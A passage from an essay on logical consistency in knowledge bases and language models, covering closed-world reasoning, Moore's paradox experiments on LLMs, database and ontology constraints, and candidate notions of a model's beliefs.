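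Suppose a base contains d, d→m and m→a ("if Rex is a mammal, Rex is an animal"), and a program works backward from each query but stops after using one rule. When the query is whether Rex is an animal, the program finds m→a, replaces the goal a with m, and stops. Under the open-world assumption it would return no answer, which is compatible with the base. Under the closed-world assumption it would answer that Rex is not an animal, which contradicts the base because the three stored sentences entail a.

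Reiter's proof that closing the world cannot make a consistent Horn base inconsistent does not apply here. The proof concerns atoms that cannot be derived from the base, but a can be derived in two steps. Closing the world is therefore safe only for a program whose procedure finds every derivation.

Clark (1978), in *Negation as Failure*, prevents such errors by allowing a program to infer ¬P only if every possible proof of P fails, so running out of time does not count as failure. He showed that every negative fact inferred this way follows from a "completed" database, which treats the stored clauses for each relation as its full definition. If d→m is the only clause that leads to m, the completed version is "Rex is a mammal if and only if Rex is a dog".

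Clark's rule sometimes gives no answer where Reiter's convention does. Suppose the only rule about Rex's whereabouts is "if Rex is at home, Rex is at home". A program working backward from the goal "Rex is at home" replaces that goal with itself forever. Because the search never fails, the program never infers that Rex is not at home. Reiter's convention makes "Rex is at home" false because it cannot be proved.

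A test that accepts only "yes" or "no" from a language model rules out silence in a similar way.

### Is consistency without closure too cheap?

If silence is always allowed, a system can stay consistent by saying very little. Someone who asserts that Rex is a dog and that if Rex is a dog, he is a mammal, but says they don't know whether Rex is a mammal, has not contradicted themselves, but their reasoning has clearly gone wrong. We might therefore want to require closure as well as consistency, so that a knowledge base must also assert everything that follows from what it asserts.

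Closure is a very demanding standard. Harman (1984), in *Logic and Reasoning*, argued that the laws of logic are not rules for changing one's beliefs. Modus ponens describes what follows from what, without exception, but a person who believes p and "if p then q", and then notices that q is absurd, should often give up one of those beliefs instead of adopting q. Even when q is acceptable, there may be no point in adding it, because the mind is finite and filling it with trivial consequences would be "a terrible waste of time".

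Harman's worry about clutter applies only to explicit beliefs. People implicitly believe endless simple sums, such as 10,001 + 1 = 10,002, without using any memory to store them. A defender of closure could therefore require only that people believe consequences implicitly. But if implicit beliefs are simply the consequences of explicit ones, everyone meets that requirement automatically, including the person who has no idea whether Rex is a mammal.

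Another difficulty is that some consequences are out of reach. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a theorem of arithmetic whose shortest proof has more steps than there are protons in the visible universe. A requirement to believe every consequence would oblige anyone who believes the axioms to believe this theorem, though nobody could ever find the proof.

Philosophers have looked for weaker principles. The encyclopedia follows a scheme by John MacFarlane that yields 18 candidates. They differ in whether they state an obligation, a permission or a reason, whether they tell people to believe the conclusion or only not to disbelieve it, and how much of the principle the "ought" governs. One candidate requires only that people not believe the premises of a valid argument while disbelieving its conclusion, which closely matches the compatibility of A with D. It avoids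 the clutter problem because people can satisfy it without having any view on the conclusion. It also lets them respond to an absurd conclusion by giving up a premise.

Compatibility has costs of its own, however. Someone who denies the theorem with the astronomically long proof violates it through no fault that they could have detected. It also conflicts with the preface paradox. An author has carefully researched every claim in a book, and believes each one. Knowing how often careful books contain errors, the author also believes that at least one claim is false, and so disbelieves the conjunction of them all. That conjunction follows from the individual claims, so the author has broken the rule by being reasonably modest. (Replacing outright belief with degrees of belief eases the problem, because small doubts about many claims can add up to a large doubt about their conjunction.)

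Harman concluded that even "Avoid inconsistency!" has exceptions. A person who discovers a contradiction among their beliefs may see no good way to remove it, and may do best to live with it while keeping it isolated from their other beliefs. That is sensible advice for people, who do not infer everything from a contradiction, but it would be much riskier for a program with all the rules of classical logic, which could derive any sentence from a contradiction.

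Cherniak (1981), in *Minimal Rationality*, proposed a standard between closure and no inference at all. A minimally rational agent makes some but not all of the sound inferences open to it, and eliminates some but not all of its inconsistencies. We can expect the agent to see direct consequences and avoid blatant contradictions, but we can expect less of it as the inferences get harder. Cherniak sets a minimum because we attribute beliefs to people to predict what they will do. If someone drew no conclusions from their beliefs, knowing those beliefs would not help us predict anything.

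By this standard, the person who has no idea whether Rex is a mammal does badly, because the conclusion is one obvious step away, while a person who is silent about a theorem with a thousand-step proof does not. The standard is vague, since inferences don't stop being obvious at a fixed number of steps, and what is obvious to one reasoner may be hard for another. Still, the objection is right that consistency does not measure the ability to draw conclusions. But closure is a poor remedy, because it requires every conclusion regardless of difficulty or use. It makes more sense to measure the ability to draw conclusions separately, by asking about consequences of increasing difficulty and recording silence and denial as different results.

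### Consistent but absurd to assert

Some sentences are consistent but absurd to assert. The best-known example comes from the philosopher G. E. Moore, who in 1942 discussed sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is". This sentence is consistent because it can rain without the speaker believing it, so some interpretation makes both halves true. The absurdity arises only when the sentence is asserted in the first person and present tense, since "It is raining, but Robin doesn't believe it" is an ordinary remark.

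The usual explanation is that speakers represent themselves as believing what they assert. By asserting the first half of Moore's sentence, the speaker claims to believe that it is raining, and the second half denies that belief. The conflict is between the act of asserting the first half and the content of the second, so a definition of consistency based only on content does not rule the sentence out.

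A true sentence can become false when an editor adds it to a knowledge base. For example, "Rex is brown, but this base does not entail that Rex is brown" may well be true if the base lacks information about colour. But once the base contains that sentence, it entails that Rex is brown, so the second half of the sentence is false.

Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, ran the first test of Moore's paradox on language models. They used twelve models: eleven with downloadable weights, from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. Each model ran with its step-by-step reasoning switched off and then on. From 200 simple statements, such as "The side gate is closed", the researchers built sentences of three types:

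- Moorean: "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that."
- Coherent: "The side gate is closed, but that's okay."
- Contradictory: "The side gate is closed, but it isn't."

They told the models that a speaker named Robin had sincerely made the statement, and asked whether it made sense. Except for Haiku with reasoning, the models accepted the coherent sentences most often, the Moorean sentences less often and the contradictions least often, which is also how people rank them. With reasoning on, the Qwen models and Haiku rejected the Moorean sentences, while the K2 and Gemma models still accepted them about half the time.

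The models might have memorised that sentences of this form are bad. To test this, Zheng and colleagues reworded the second half or inserted other material between the halves. No model family accepted the altered sentences more often than the originals. The researchers then kept the wording but changed the situation. A teacher asks Robin to read a sentence from a worksheet and add a comment, and Robin says, "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." This should no longer seem odd, because reading a sentence aloud does not imply that the reader believes it.

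| Sentence | Change in acceptance, reasoning on | Change in acceptance, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| Moorean, first half read from the worksheet | +53 points | +40 points |
| Coherent | +6 points | +15 points |
| Moorean, first half not on the worksheet | −4 points | +10 points |

The last row uses "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", spoken in the same classroom. Its small changes show that the setting alone did not make Moorean sentences acceptable. Most of the models distinguished asserting a sentence from reading it out.

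Zheng and colleagues also tested whether the models reached these judgements by considering what a speaker in Robin's position could properly say. They described twelve situations and asked each model how likely Robin was to say various sentences in each. Separately, they gave the model a sentence and asked which situations Robin might be in. The two sets of answers would match if a model interpreted Robin using its own expectations about speakers, but in most cases they did not. In one situation, Robin has good evidence that something is true, but a feeling keeps her from believing it. Most of the models expected her to say that it was false and ruled out her saying the Moorean sentence. Yet when they were given the Moorean sentence, they answered that she might be in this situation.

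Reasoning made such mismatches more common. When a model had ruled out the Moorean sentence in a situation, it sometimes still accepted that situation as an explanation of the sentence. This happened in 2% to 34% of such situations without reasoning, depending on the model family, and in 27% to 58% with it.

The models' written reasoning suggests that they often applied a rule instead. Zheng and colleagues collected 1,741 reasoning traces and had another language model classify the steps. When the models had no context for Robin's remark, in 70% of the traces they stated a rule (usually that sincere assertion implies belief, or the name of Moore's paradox) and immediately rejected the sentence. None of the traces contained reasoning from Robin's evidence and beliefs to what she could assert. Haiku sometimes applied the rule where it did not fit. Zheng and colleagues count the sentence as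 acceptable when a feeling overrides Robin's evidence, but Haiku cited the rule every time in that situation and rejected the sentence in about half of the cases.

Reasoning traces do not always reflect how a model arrives at its answer, so Zheng and colleagues treat them as further behaviour, not as proof of a mechanism. The mismatch between the two sets of ratings is stronger evidence because it does not depend on the traces. The study covers only English sentences built from templates and includes none of the largest proprietary models. The models also judged Robin's assertions, not their own, so a model could pass every test and still assert things it would say it does not believe if asked directly.

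## Which rules decide whether stored facts conflict?

"Ann was born in Paris" and "Ann was born in London" are logically compatible, even though they look contradictory. Neither sentence is the negation of the other, and an interpretation can make both true by linking Ann to both cities through the relation "born in".

People see a conflict because they know that nobody has two birthplaces. A knowledge base has to contain that knowledge as a rule: for all x, y and z, if x was born in y and x was born in z, then y = z. Applied to Ann, the rule yields Paris = London. This is false but not a contradiction, because an interpretation in first-order logic assigns an object to each name and may assign the same object to two names, as it should for "Bombay" and "Mumbai". A contradiction follows only if the base also contains Paris ≠ London.

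| Added to the two birthplace facts | Result |
|---|---|
| nothing | consistent |
| Paris ≠ London | consistent, and Ann has two birthplaces |
| the one-birthplace rule | consistent, and Paris is London |
| both | inconsistent |

Storing an inequality for every pair of names is laborious, since a thousand place names form 499,500 pairs. Databases normally assume instead that different names always denote different things, which is called the unique name assumption. Reiter listed it with the closed-world assumption among the conventions that turn a database into a theory of first-order logic (*Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Database Theory*, 1981). But OWL, the standard language for ontologies on the web, does not make this assumption (Motik, Horrocks and Sattler, *Bridging the Gap Between OWL and Relational Databases*, 2009). If Ann's birthplace is stored as both Paris and London, and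 a rule allows each person only one birthplace, a program reasoning in OWL would infer that Paris and London are the same city.

Logic assumes that each name denotes a single thing within one interpretation, but real data can violate this assumption. *A Knowledge-Level View of Consistent Query Answers* (Evangelista, 2004) gives an example in which a company's office in one city records Jane Smith's social security number as 123, and its office in another city records it as 456. Each office's records satisfy the rule that an employee has one number, but the combined records break it. If the company employs two people called Jane Smith, however, both numbers may be correct.

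### Birthplaces, capitals and borders

A relation is functional if each subject has at most one value for it. Sharing a border is not functional, because France borders both Spain and Germany. Adding Belgium to a list of France's neighbours therefore creates no conflict unless some other rule forbids it. The list may still be incomplete or contain mistakes.

Database designers write functional rules as dependencies between columns. A table in Chomicki's *Database Consistency* (2008) lists Gates of Redmond twice, with salaries of 20 million and 30 million. This breaks the rule that a name determines a city and a salary. Chomicki defines a consistent database as one that satisfies a given set of constraints, so the table would be consistent if the set did not include this rule.

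But treating birthplace as functional is too simple. Anyone born in Paris was also born in France, and Paris ≠ France, so the one-birthplace rule makes two true sentences contradict each other. This can happen even if an editor stores only one birthplace. Suppose the base contains "Ann was born in Paris", "Paris is in France", and the rule that anyone born in a place was born in every place that contains it. Together these entail that Ann was born in France, so she has two birthplaces, which violates the one-birthplace rule.

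A narrower rule, that nobody has two cities of birth, avoids this problem and still makes Paris and London conflict. But it misses the conflict between "born in London" and "born in France", because France is not a city. Detecting this conflict also requires a rule that nobody has two countries of birth, and the facts that London is in the United Kingdom and that the United Kingdom and France are different countries.

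Some relations are functional only at a given time. Countries occasionally move their capitals, so Wikidata's *Help:Property constraints portal/Single value* describes a way to allow several capitals if the entries differ in a specified qualifier, such as a date. The page names place of birth as a property that "generally only has a single value", but also lets editors keep several birthplaces when sources disagree and mark the most trustworthy one as preferred. Two birthplaces for one person in Wikidata may therefore record a disagreement between sources rather than a claim that both are correct.

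### What does it mean to satisfy a rule?

The one-birthplace rule forbids certain combinations of facts. Other rules require facts to be present, and for these it is less obvious what counts as compliance. In 1988 Reiter discussed the rule that every employee has a social security number, and compared three accounts of when a base satisfies such a constraint:

- Consistency account: at least one interpretation makes both the base and the constraint true.
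- Entailment account: the base entails the constraint.
- Knowledge account: the constraint is true of what the base "knows".

Reiter himself had used the entailment account a few years earlier. He now rejected both it and the consistency account, using two very small knowledge bases.

The first knowledge base contains only "Mary is an employee". A designer who imposes the constraint wants an entry for Mary's number, so the base should fail. But it passes under the consistency account, because the base and the constraint are both true in an interpretation where Mary's number is 123. That account can never detect a missing entry, because some interpretation will always supply the missing fact.

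The other base is empty, so it has no employee with a missing entry and ought to pass. But every interpretation satisfies an empty base, including those in which somebody is employed and has no number. The base therefore does not entail the constraint, and it fails under the entailment account. Storing complete records would not help, because no list of facts about named people entails a rule about all employees. If the base contains "Mary is an employee" and "Mary's number is 123", it is still satisfied by interpretations with a second employee whom it does not mention and who has no number.

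Reiter's own proposal was that constraints describe the contents of the base and not the outside world. To express this he used an operator K, read as "the base knows that", from the query language of Hector Levesque. Kp is true if the base entails p. For a base that stores only "p or q", the answer to the query p is "unknown", but the answer to Kp is "no". With K, the rule about employees becomes

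for every x, if K(x is an employee), then there is a y such that K(x's number is y).

A base satisfies the constraint if posing the constraint as a query returns "yes". The base that lists Mary without a number fails because no particular number is hers in every interpretation that satisfies the base. The empty base passes because it has no known employees.

| Base | Intended verdict | Consistency | Entailment | Knowledge |
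|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary is an employee | fail | pass | fail | fail |
| empty | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Mary is an employee with number 123 | pass | pass | fail | pass |

The constraint's meaning depends on where K appears. If its second half reads "K(there is a y such that x's number is y)", the base has to entail that Mary has a number, but it doesn't have to entail which one. A base that stores only "Mary has some number" satisfies this version but violates the original. Reiter intended the weaker version for databases that allow a placeholder for an unknown value.

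Evangelista also applies K to functional rules. If the base knows that a person's number is y and that it is z, it must know that y = z. The logic in the thesis has the unique name assumption built in, so a base with two birthplaces for Ann breaks the corresponding rule about birthplaces. The base remains consistent because the rule is not one of its sentences, and it still gives sensible answers about everyone else. If the designer had stored the rule in the base, the two birthplaces would have caused explosion.

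### Closing a base that contains "or"

Evangelista notes that the consistency and entailment accounts agree under the closed-world assumption. For a base that is a plain list of facts, only one interpretation is left if different names denote different things, nothing exists beyond what the list names, and every unlisted fact is false. A constraint that is true in some remaining interpretation is therefore true in all of them. In Mary's case, that interpretation contains no number for her, so both accounts give "fail". For the empty base, it contains no employees, so both give "pass".

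This way of doing without K does not work for every base, because closing a base that contains "or" can create a contradiction, as it did for the base that placed Rex in the kitchen or the garden. Reiter described a database of four people, a, b, c and d, and two cities, B and V. It stores that a is in B, that b is in V, and that everyone is in B or in V. Under the open-world assumption, the answer to "Where is everybody?" is that a is in B, b is in V, and c and d are each in B or in V.

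Let p be "c is in B" and q be "c is in V". The base entails "p or q" but neither p nor q. The naive closed-world assumption adds the negation of every atom that the original base does not entail, so it adds both ¬p and ¬q, which makes the base inconsistent. Adding only one of them would keep the base consistent, because the other atom could still be true.

A more careful convention considers only minimal interpretations, in which no true atom could become false without making a stored sentence false. There are two for c, one with only p true and one with only q true. The convention rules out c being in both cities but doesn't determine which city c is in.

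The contradiction in the closed base also depends on the rule that everyone is in B or V. Without that rule, the closed base would be consistent and would place c and d in neither city. Rewritten with K, the rule requires the base, for each person, to entail that the person is in B or to entail that the person is in V. Used as a constraint, this version would identify c and d as people whose location is missing. The same English sentence thus produces an indefinite answer, a contradiction or a report of missing data, depending on how the system uses it.

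### Ontologies infer where databases check

Motik and colleagues describe an application for tax returns in which every person must have a social security number. A relational database, which stores facts in tables, rejects a new person entered without a number. An OWL system accepts the person and infers that they have some unknown number. If another rule allows only one number per person and somebody has two on record, the OWL system infers that the two numbers are the same.

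The rule is the same sentence of first-order logic in both systems, but the database treats its stored facts as one complete interpretation and tests whether the rule is true in it. The OWL system considers every interpretation that satisfies both the facts and the rules, so a rule fills in missing information and conflicts with the facts only if no such interpretation exists.

OWL's behaviour is useful when information is incomplete. Suppose married people qualify for a tax cut. If Peter ticks the "Married" box without naming his spouse, an OWL system can still derive that he qualifies. But designers often intend OWL rules as checks. Motik and colleagues cite BioPAX, an ontology for exchanging data between biological databases, which has a rule meant to ensure that only certain types of object have names. An OWL system instead infers that any named object belongs to one of those types. It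 therefore never reports a wrongly typed entry, and the extra inferences slow it down.

Their solution lets designers choose which rules the system uses for inference and which it uses for checking. For example, "every student is a person" could be an inference rule, and "every person has a social security number" a checking rule. If Peter and Paul are students and only Peter's number is on record, the system infers that both are people and reports a violation for Paul. The right split depends mainly on the application, so different applications may split the same ontology differently.

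Testing the checks only against what the other rules entail can miss violations. Suppose Shere Khan is a cat and every cat is a tiger or a leopard. The designer adds two checks, that tigers are carnivores and that leopards are carnivores. The base entails neither "Shere Khan is a tiger" nor "Shere Khan is a leopard", so neither check applies to him and both pass. Yet the base does not entail that he is a carnivore, although he would be one if the two checks were ordinary rules. Versions written with Reiter's K would pass for the same reason. Motik and colleagues therefore test checks against minimal interpretations. Shere Khan is a tiger in one and a leopard in another, and he is not a carnivore in either, so the system reports a violation.

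They proved that once a base passes its checks, a program can ignore those checks and still find every answer to a broad class of positive queries. Negative answers may be lost. If m→¬f served only as a check on the Rex base, the system would still flag f when an editor added it, but could no longer derive ¬f.

Many practitioners write their checks in a separate language, such as the Shapes Constraint Language (SHACL), which checks data stored as statements with a subject, a property and a value. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which maintains web standards, has recommended a version of SHACL since 2017. Its newer draft, *SHACL 1.2 Core* (2026), opens with an example in which a person may have at most one social security number. A program compares the data with such rules and reports any violations. Designers can also specify inferences for the program to make before it checks the data.

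### Consistent with respect to which rules?

Whether Ann's two birthplaces conflict depends on which rules are in force, whether different names can refer to the same thing, and, for rules that require facts, whether the system infers those facts or checks for them. The enlarged Rex base seemed inconsistent on its own only because its stored sentences included the relevant rules. Calling a set of facts inconsistent therefore requires stating the rules used. People who design consistency tests for language models must also choose and state their rules. In classical logic, removing rules can never make a consistent set inconsistent, so a good result is easier to get on a test with few rules.

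A count of violations reflects changes in the rules as well as errors in the data. *Formalizing Repairs for Wikidata Constraint Violations* (Ferranti, Guimarães and colleagues, 2025) compared Wikidata's contents in 2019 and 2023. Violations of single-value rules rose from 2.8 million to 95 million. About 675,000 of the 2019 violations had disappeared, and in 73% of these cases editors had deleted the rule. Another rule requires cast members of films and other productions to have an occupation from a given list. Editors added 14 occupations to the list and removed two, which resolved 396,000 violations and caused 863,000 new ones.

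A violation also doesn't show whether the fact or the rule is wrong. *Integrity Constraints Revisited* (1996) deals with this by separating a database's ordinary contents, which may be false, from information that is guaranteed to be true, and judging violations against the guaranteed part. That works for a rule such as "nobody has two cities of birth" if the designers guarantee it. Wikidata's editors don't guarantee their rules. Slides from Data Quality Days (2022) quote them describing constraints as "hints, not firm restrictions", and the help page on single values says some violations are legitimate exceptions that need no correction.

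## What in a language model could count as its knowledge base?

A consistency test checks a set of facts against rules, but a language model's weights contain no sentences, so the tester must first choose which sentences to attribute to the model. The four main candidates for its knowledge base are the text it produces, its dispositions to answer questions, the probabilities it assigns, and internal states that researchers read with separate programs called probes. The same model can be consistent by one of these and inconsistent by another.

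### What a knowledge base has that a language model lacks

Razniewski, Yates and colleagues (2021), in *Language Models As or For Knowledge Bases*, compared Wikidata with GPT-3. An editor can look up whether Wikidata contains a fact, and can list everything it contains. GPT-3 gives only probabilities in response to a prompt. For Alan Turing's birthplace, it gave the correct answer, London, a probability of 83%. For the citizenship of the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who is a citizen of France and the United States, it gave France 67%, Canada 26% and the United States very little. Wikidata listed only France, so its entry was incomplete but contained no error.

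GPT-3 did worst on prompts where the correct answer was "none". Alan Turing never married, and Wikidata records this with a "no value" statement, but GPT-3 continued "Alan Turing married" with "Sara Lavington", with a probability of 21%. Asked to complete a sentence about the first woman on the moon, it named astronauts who never landed there. A prompt that has to be completed with a name doesn't let the model say that there is no such person or decline to answer.

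Errors were also hard to correct. GPT-3 placed Turing's death in Warrington instead of Wilmslow. Razniewski and colleagues suspected that this came from reports of a plaque at 2 Warrington Crescent in London, near his birthplace, but they couldn't confirm it, and GPT-3 had no entry for an editor to change. However, GPT-3 correctly named several of Turing's colleagues. This relation is missing from all the major knowledge bases, whose designers fix the list of relations in advance. Razniewski and colleagues concluded that language models could help editors check new facts but could not replace the knowledge base.

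Models have become far more accurate since then, but they still keep what they learn in weights. *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists six advantages of written records over knowledge in weights: people can inspect, edit, combine, pass on and test them, and trace them to a source.

### Two senses of "implicit"

Gao and colleagues call knowledge implicit when it exists only in a model's parameters or activations (the numbers the network computes while processing a text). Levesque instead calls a belief implicit if it follows from explicit ones, as "Rex is a mammal" follows from the Rex base. A language model may contain "Paris is the capital of France" implicitly in Gao and colleagues' sense, because training has disposed it to give that answer although no file contains the sentence.

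Neither sense implies the other. Training may leave a model disposed to affirm that Rex is a dog and that dogs are mammals, but not that Rex is a mammal. The conclusion is then implicit in what the model affirms but is not in its weights. Or the model may have learned the conclusion directly from a text about Rex. A correct answer doesn't show whether the model derived the conclusion or learned it directly, but the difference matters for corrections. Deleting "Rex is a dog" from the Rex base also removes "Rex is a mammal", whereas retraining a model to correct the first sentence may leave the second unchanged.

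### Text and dispositions

For each candidate, the logical notions need a counterpart:

| Candidate | The base contains a sentence if | Negation | Derivation | Update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | the model writes it as an assertion | the model writes the negated sentence | the model writes out the steps | the model adds or retracts sentences |
| Dispositions | the model would affirm it across a chosen range of prompts | it would answer "no", or affirm the negated sentence | it would also affirm the consequence | earlier text or further training changes its answers |
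| Probabilities | its probability exceeds a threshold | the negated sentence exceeds the threshold | the consequence exceeds it too | earlier text or further training shifts the numbers |
| Internal states | a probe reads the activations as "true" | the probe reads them as "false" | the probe reads "true" for the consequence | earlier text, training or direct intervention changes the activations |

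Text is the easiest candidate to collect, and a transcript is already a finite list of sentences. But much of what a model writes is fiction, quotation or argument on request. Zheng and colleagues found that most models could tell whether a character was asserting a sentence or only reading it out. A model that can recognize assertions may still not be able to make them, and philosophers dispute whether any language model can. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, points out that a bare model does nothing until someone embeds it in a larger system, such as a chatbot app. He thinks belief is closely connected to behaviour, so he finds the word "belief" more fitting for these larger systems, especially as they become more sophisticated.

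A transcript also leaves out everything nobody asked about. Two transcripts from the same model can each be consistent and still contradict each other.

A model's dispositions to answer cover questions nobody has asked it, but someone has to decide which prompts count. *A Review on Language Models as Knowledge Bases* (AlKhamissi, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "Albert Einstein was born in" and "The hometown of Albert Einstein is". The user of a knowledge base turns both into the same query and gets the same city, but a language model may give two different answers. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test for lying, deals with this by crediting a model with a belief only if its answers agree across several related questions, and reports that larger models pass this check more often.

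Requiring the answers to agree suits a test for lying, but in a test for consistency it would exclude every sentence on which they conflict, making the knowledge base look more consistent than the answers were. If a single "yes" is enough for membership, the base can include both a sentence and its negation. A consistency test therefore has to keep the conflicting answers and record which prompt produced each one.

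A model can also deny a statement in two ways, by answering "no" to "Can birds fly?" or by affirming "Birds cannot fly". A model that does one should do the other, but AlKhamissi and colleagues cite work in which early models accepted both "Birds can fly" and "Birds cannot fly", apparently because the word "not" had little effect on them.

A model's dispositions can change without any change to its weights. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025), GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted by 54.7% after ten rounds of discussion about moral dilemmas and safety, and Grok 4's views on political issues shifted by 27.2% after it processed texts from the opposing side. A definition of the knowledge base in terms of dispositions therefore has to specify what text comes before the question.

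### Knowledge as a hidden set of formulas

Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, connect dispositions with formal logic. They assume that a model has a hidden knowledge base of atomic formulas, such as "Paris is in France", but no single view about which of them are true. Instead it has a mixture of valuations (interpretations, in the vocabulary used for the Rex base), each with a probability. The degree to which f entails g is then

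P(f ⊨ g) = 1 − (total probability of the valuations that make f true and g false).

Suppose a model gives 80% to a valuation in which Rex is a dog and a mammal, 15% to one in which he is a dog but not a mammal, and 5% to one in which he is neither. Then "Rex is a dog" entails "Rex is a mammal" to degree 0.85. (As with d→m, a valuation in which Rex is not a dog counts in favour. A sentence that is false in nearly every valuation therefore entails almost anything to a high degree.)

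Nobody can observe these valuations, and Wu and colleagues regard estimating their probabilities directly as ill-defined. They assume instead that different contexts draw out different valuations. Their test puts an irrelevant sentence on the same topic before a question, such as "An artist might release an EP during any year of their career" before a question about which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019. They collected 30 answers with such sentences and 30 without, and measured the distance between the two distributions of answers. Their score, C3, is one minus that distance, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

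The evaluation covered 16 models on six benchmarks, and ten more models on one of the six. C3 never uses the correct answers, but it predicted correctness fairly well. The next table gives the probability that a method scores a correct answer above an incorrect one, where 0.5 is chance. The comparison method, self-consistency, measures agreement among a model's answers when the identical question is repeated.

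| Benchmark | C3 | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic word problems | 0.917 | 0.861 |
| Code generation | 0.847 | 0.812 |
| Hard factual questions | 0.823 | 0.792 |
| Commonsense questions | 0.722 | 0.643 |
| High-school statistics | 0.597 | 0.577 |

The weak result for statistics fits the finding that the models gave wrong answers to a cluster of statistics questions and that these answers did not change across contexts.

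The experiments support C3 as a warning sign for errors, but they don't test the logical picture behind it. C3 compares a model's answers to the same question. A model that always affirmed "Rex is a dog" and "if Rex is a dog, he is a mammal", and always denied "Rex is a mammal", would get a perfect score on all three while contradicting itself. The picture also can't represent a contradictory view, because every valuation is consistent by definition. Conflict can appear only as switching between valuations.

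### Probabilities

A language model gives every possible continuation a probability above zero. If any positive probability put a sentence in the knowledge base, every model's base would contain every sentence and its negation. A threshold avoids this, but the raw probabilities measure how texts continue, not how likely a claim is to be true. A long sentence gets a low probability just because it has many words. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, therefore derive a degree of belief from the probabilities of "yes" and "no" after a question. The resulting degrees of belief in a sentence and its negation still need not add up to one.

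Models also update irregularly on new evidence. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found that they became confident and accurate when given true evidence, but responded inconsistently to conflicting evidence. Irrelevant evidence lowered their confidence, although it should have made no difference.

A single number reported by a model might mean little if the model's other behaviour didn't depend on it. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether one hidden number per case could explain many different responses. They used 500 cases from each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they gave every model 16 prompts about the same unknown. Some prompts asked for a probability, while others asked for a decision and described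 equivalent choices in different terms. For example, a model might be told that it should act if the probability exceeds one third, that missing a case is twice as bad as a false alarm, or that a bet pays two to one.

The researchers inferred the hidden number from some of the responses and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time. Weaker models were much less predictable and often applied a different threshold when the same choice was framed as a bet. For the best models, the probabilities they gave when asked directly captured over 90% of the hidden number's predictive power.

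This is good evidence that capable models can be usefully described as having degrees of belief, at least about yes-or-no unknowns. It doesn't show that a model's degrees of belief in different sentences are consistent with each other, since all 16 prompts concerned the same unknown.

The experiment also bears on whose beliefs these are, because the probability a model reports depends on the reasoning it has just written as well as on its weights. Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 12B and DeepSeek 3.2, write several separate passages of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each passage. About half of the variation in the answers for a case came from differences between the passages.

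### Internal states and the criteria for belief

A probe takes a model's activations for a sentence and classifies the sentence as true or false, without access to the sentence itself. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, argue for looking inside because the usual ways of eliciting honest beliefs from people, such as paying them for accurate forecasts, have no clear effect on a system that can't receive money. They propose four criteria for an internal state to count as belief-like, each a matter of degree:

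- Accuracy: on questions where the model ought to know the answer, the state is mostly right.
- Coherence: the state roughly obeys logic and probability, stays the same under rewording, and extends to combinations such as "p and q".
- Uniformity: the same method of reading it works for cities, numbers and other subjects.
- Use: the model relies on the state in producing its output.

No single criterion is enough. One early probe was more than 80% accurate on common facts, but when Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The probe had evidently detected something other than truth. On a list of settled facts, many properties coincide with truth, such as being easy to verify online or accepted by most Westerners.

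Coherence doesn't rule out probes that track something other than truth either. A detailed fictional world can be fully coherent, so a probe that tracked what is true in the fiction would meet this requirement. Evidence on uniformity is mixed at best, since other researchers found that the pattern for truth differed between positive and negative statements about cities.

Testing whether a model uses a representation requires changing that representation and observing how the model behaves. For example, researchers could alter the activations so that the model represents "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false. If the model then recommends a newspaper instead of an umbrella for a walk in the rain, it was probably using that representation.

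These criteria make consistency hard to test. If a probe classifies both "Rex is a fish" and "Rex is not a fish" as true, either the model has contradictory beliefs or the probe isn't measuring belief. The second explanation becomes more likely as the probe finds more contradictions. A probe can reveal isolated contradictions only if most of its readings are coherent and other evidence, such as interventions, supports the claim that it measures belief.

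Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how a model's beliefs should cohere over time. Training can change a model's beliefs by changing its weights. A conversation can change its beliefs only temporarily, because an ordinary model starts the next conversation in its original state.

### Does a text predictor have any reason to be consistent?

Hofweber and colleagues distinguish being irrational from being arational. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational, whereas a toaster is arational because no standards of rationality apply to it. They argue that a model trained only to predict text belongs with the toaster:

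1. A belief is defective if it is false. Imagining is different: nothing is wrong with imagining that you are a head chef when you aren't.
2. Training to predict text makes a model's internal states correct insofar as they help it predict that text.
3. Such a state isn't defective just because it is false, so it is not a belief.
4. The training text is full of contradictions, so a model that reproduces them is doing what it should.

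The argument is compatible with the model representing the world. But if a simpler, inaccurate picture of the world predicted the text better, that would be the right picture for the model to have.

When human raters reward truthful answers during further training, truth becomes part of the purpose of the model's internal states. A set of contradictory beliefs can't fully serve that purpose, because they can't all be true. Hofweber and colleagues think that a camera feed, or training text that designers selected for its truth, could have the same effect, but that text that merely happens to be true would not.

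Herrmann and Levinstein object to a related argument, that a model can't know anything because all it does is predict text. They reply that this confuses a system's goal with how the system achieves it. Evolution selected people for reproductive success, yet people often track the truth because doing so helps. Hofweber and colleagues can accept this, since their claim is about what a model's states are for, not whether they happen to be accurate. But if human beliefs can aim at truth because true beliefs served reproduction, Hofweber and colleagues need to explain why a model's states can't aim at truth because true representations serve prediction.

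Interpretationists reject the focus on purpose. They hold that whether something has a belief depends on how well the belief explains its actual and possible behaviour, not on its inner workings. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) applies this view to language models. On this view, a model whose behaviour was well explained by beliefs would have them, whatever its training objective.

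Hofweber and colleagues themselves raise another objection, that raters reward what they believe to be true, which isn't always true. They reply that a similar worry applies to human perception, which may connect us only with how things appear. They leave open exactly what it takes for a state to aim at truth.

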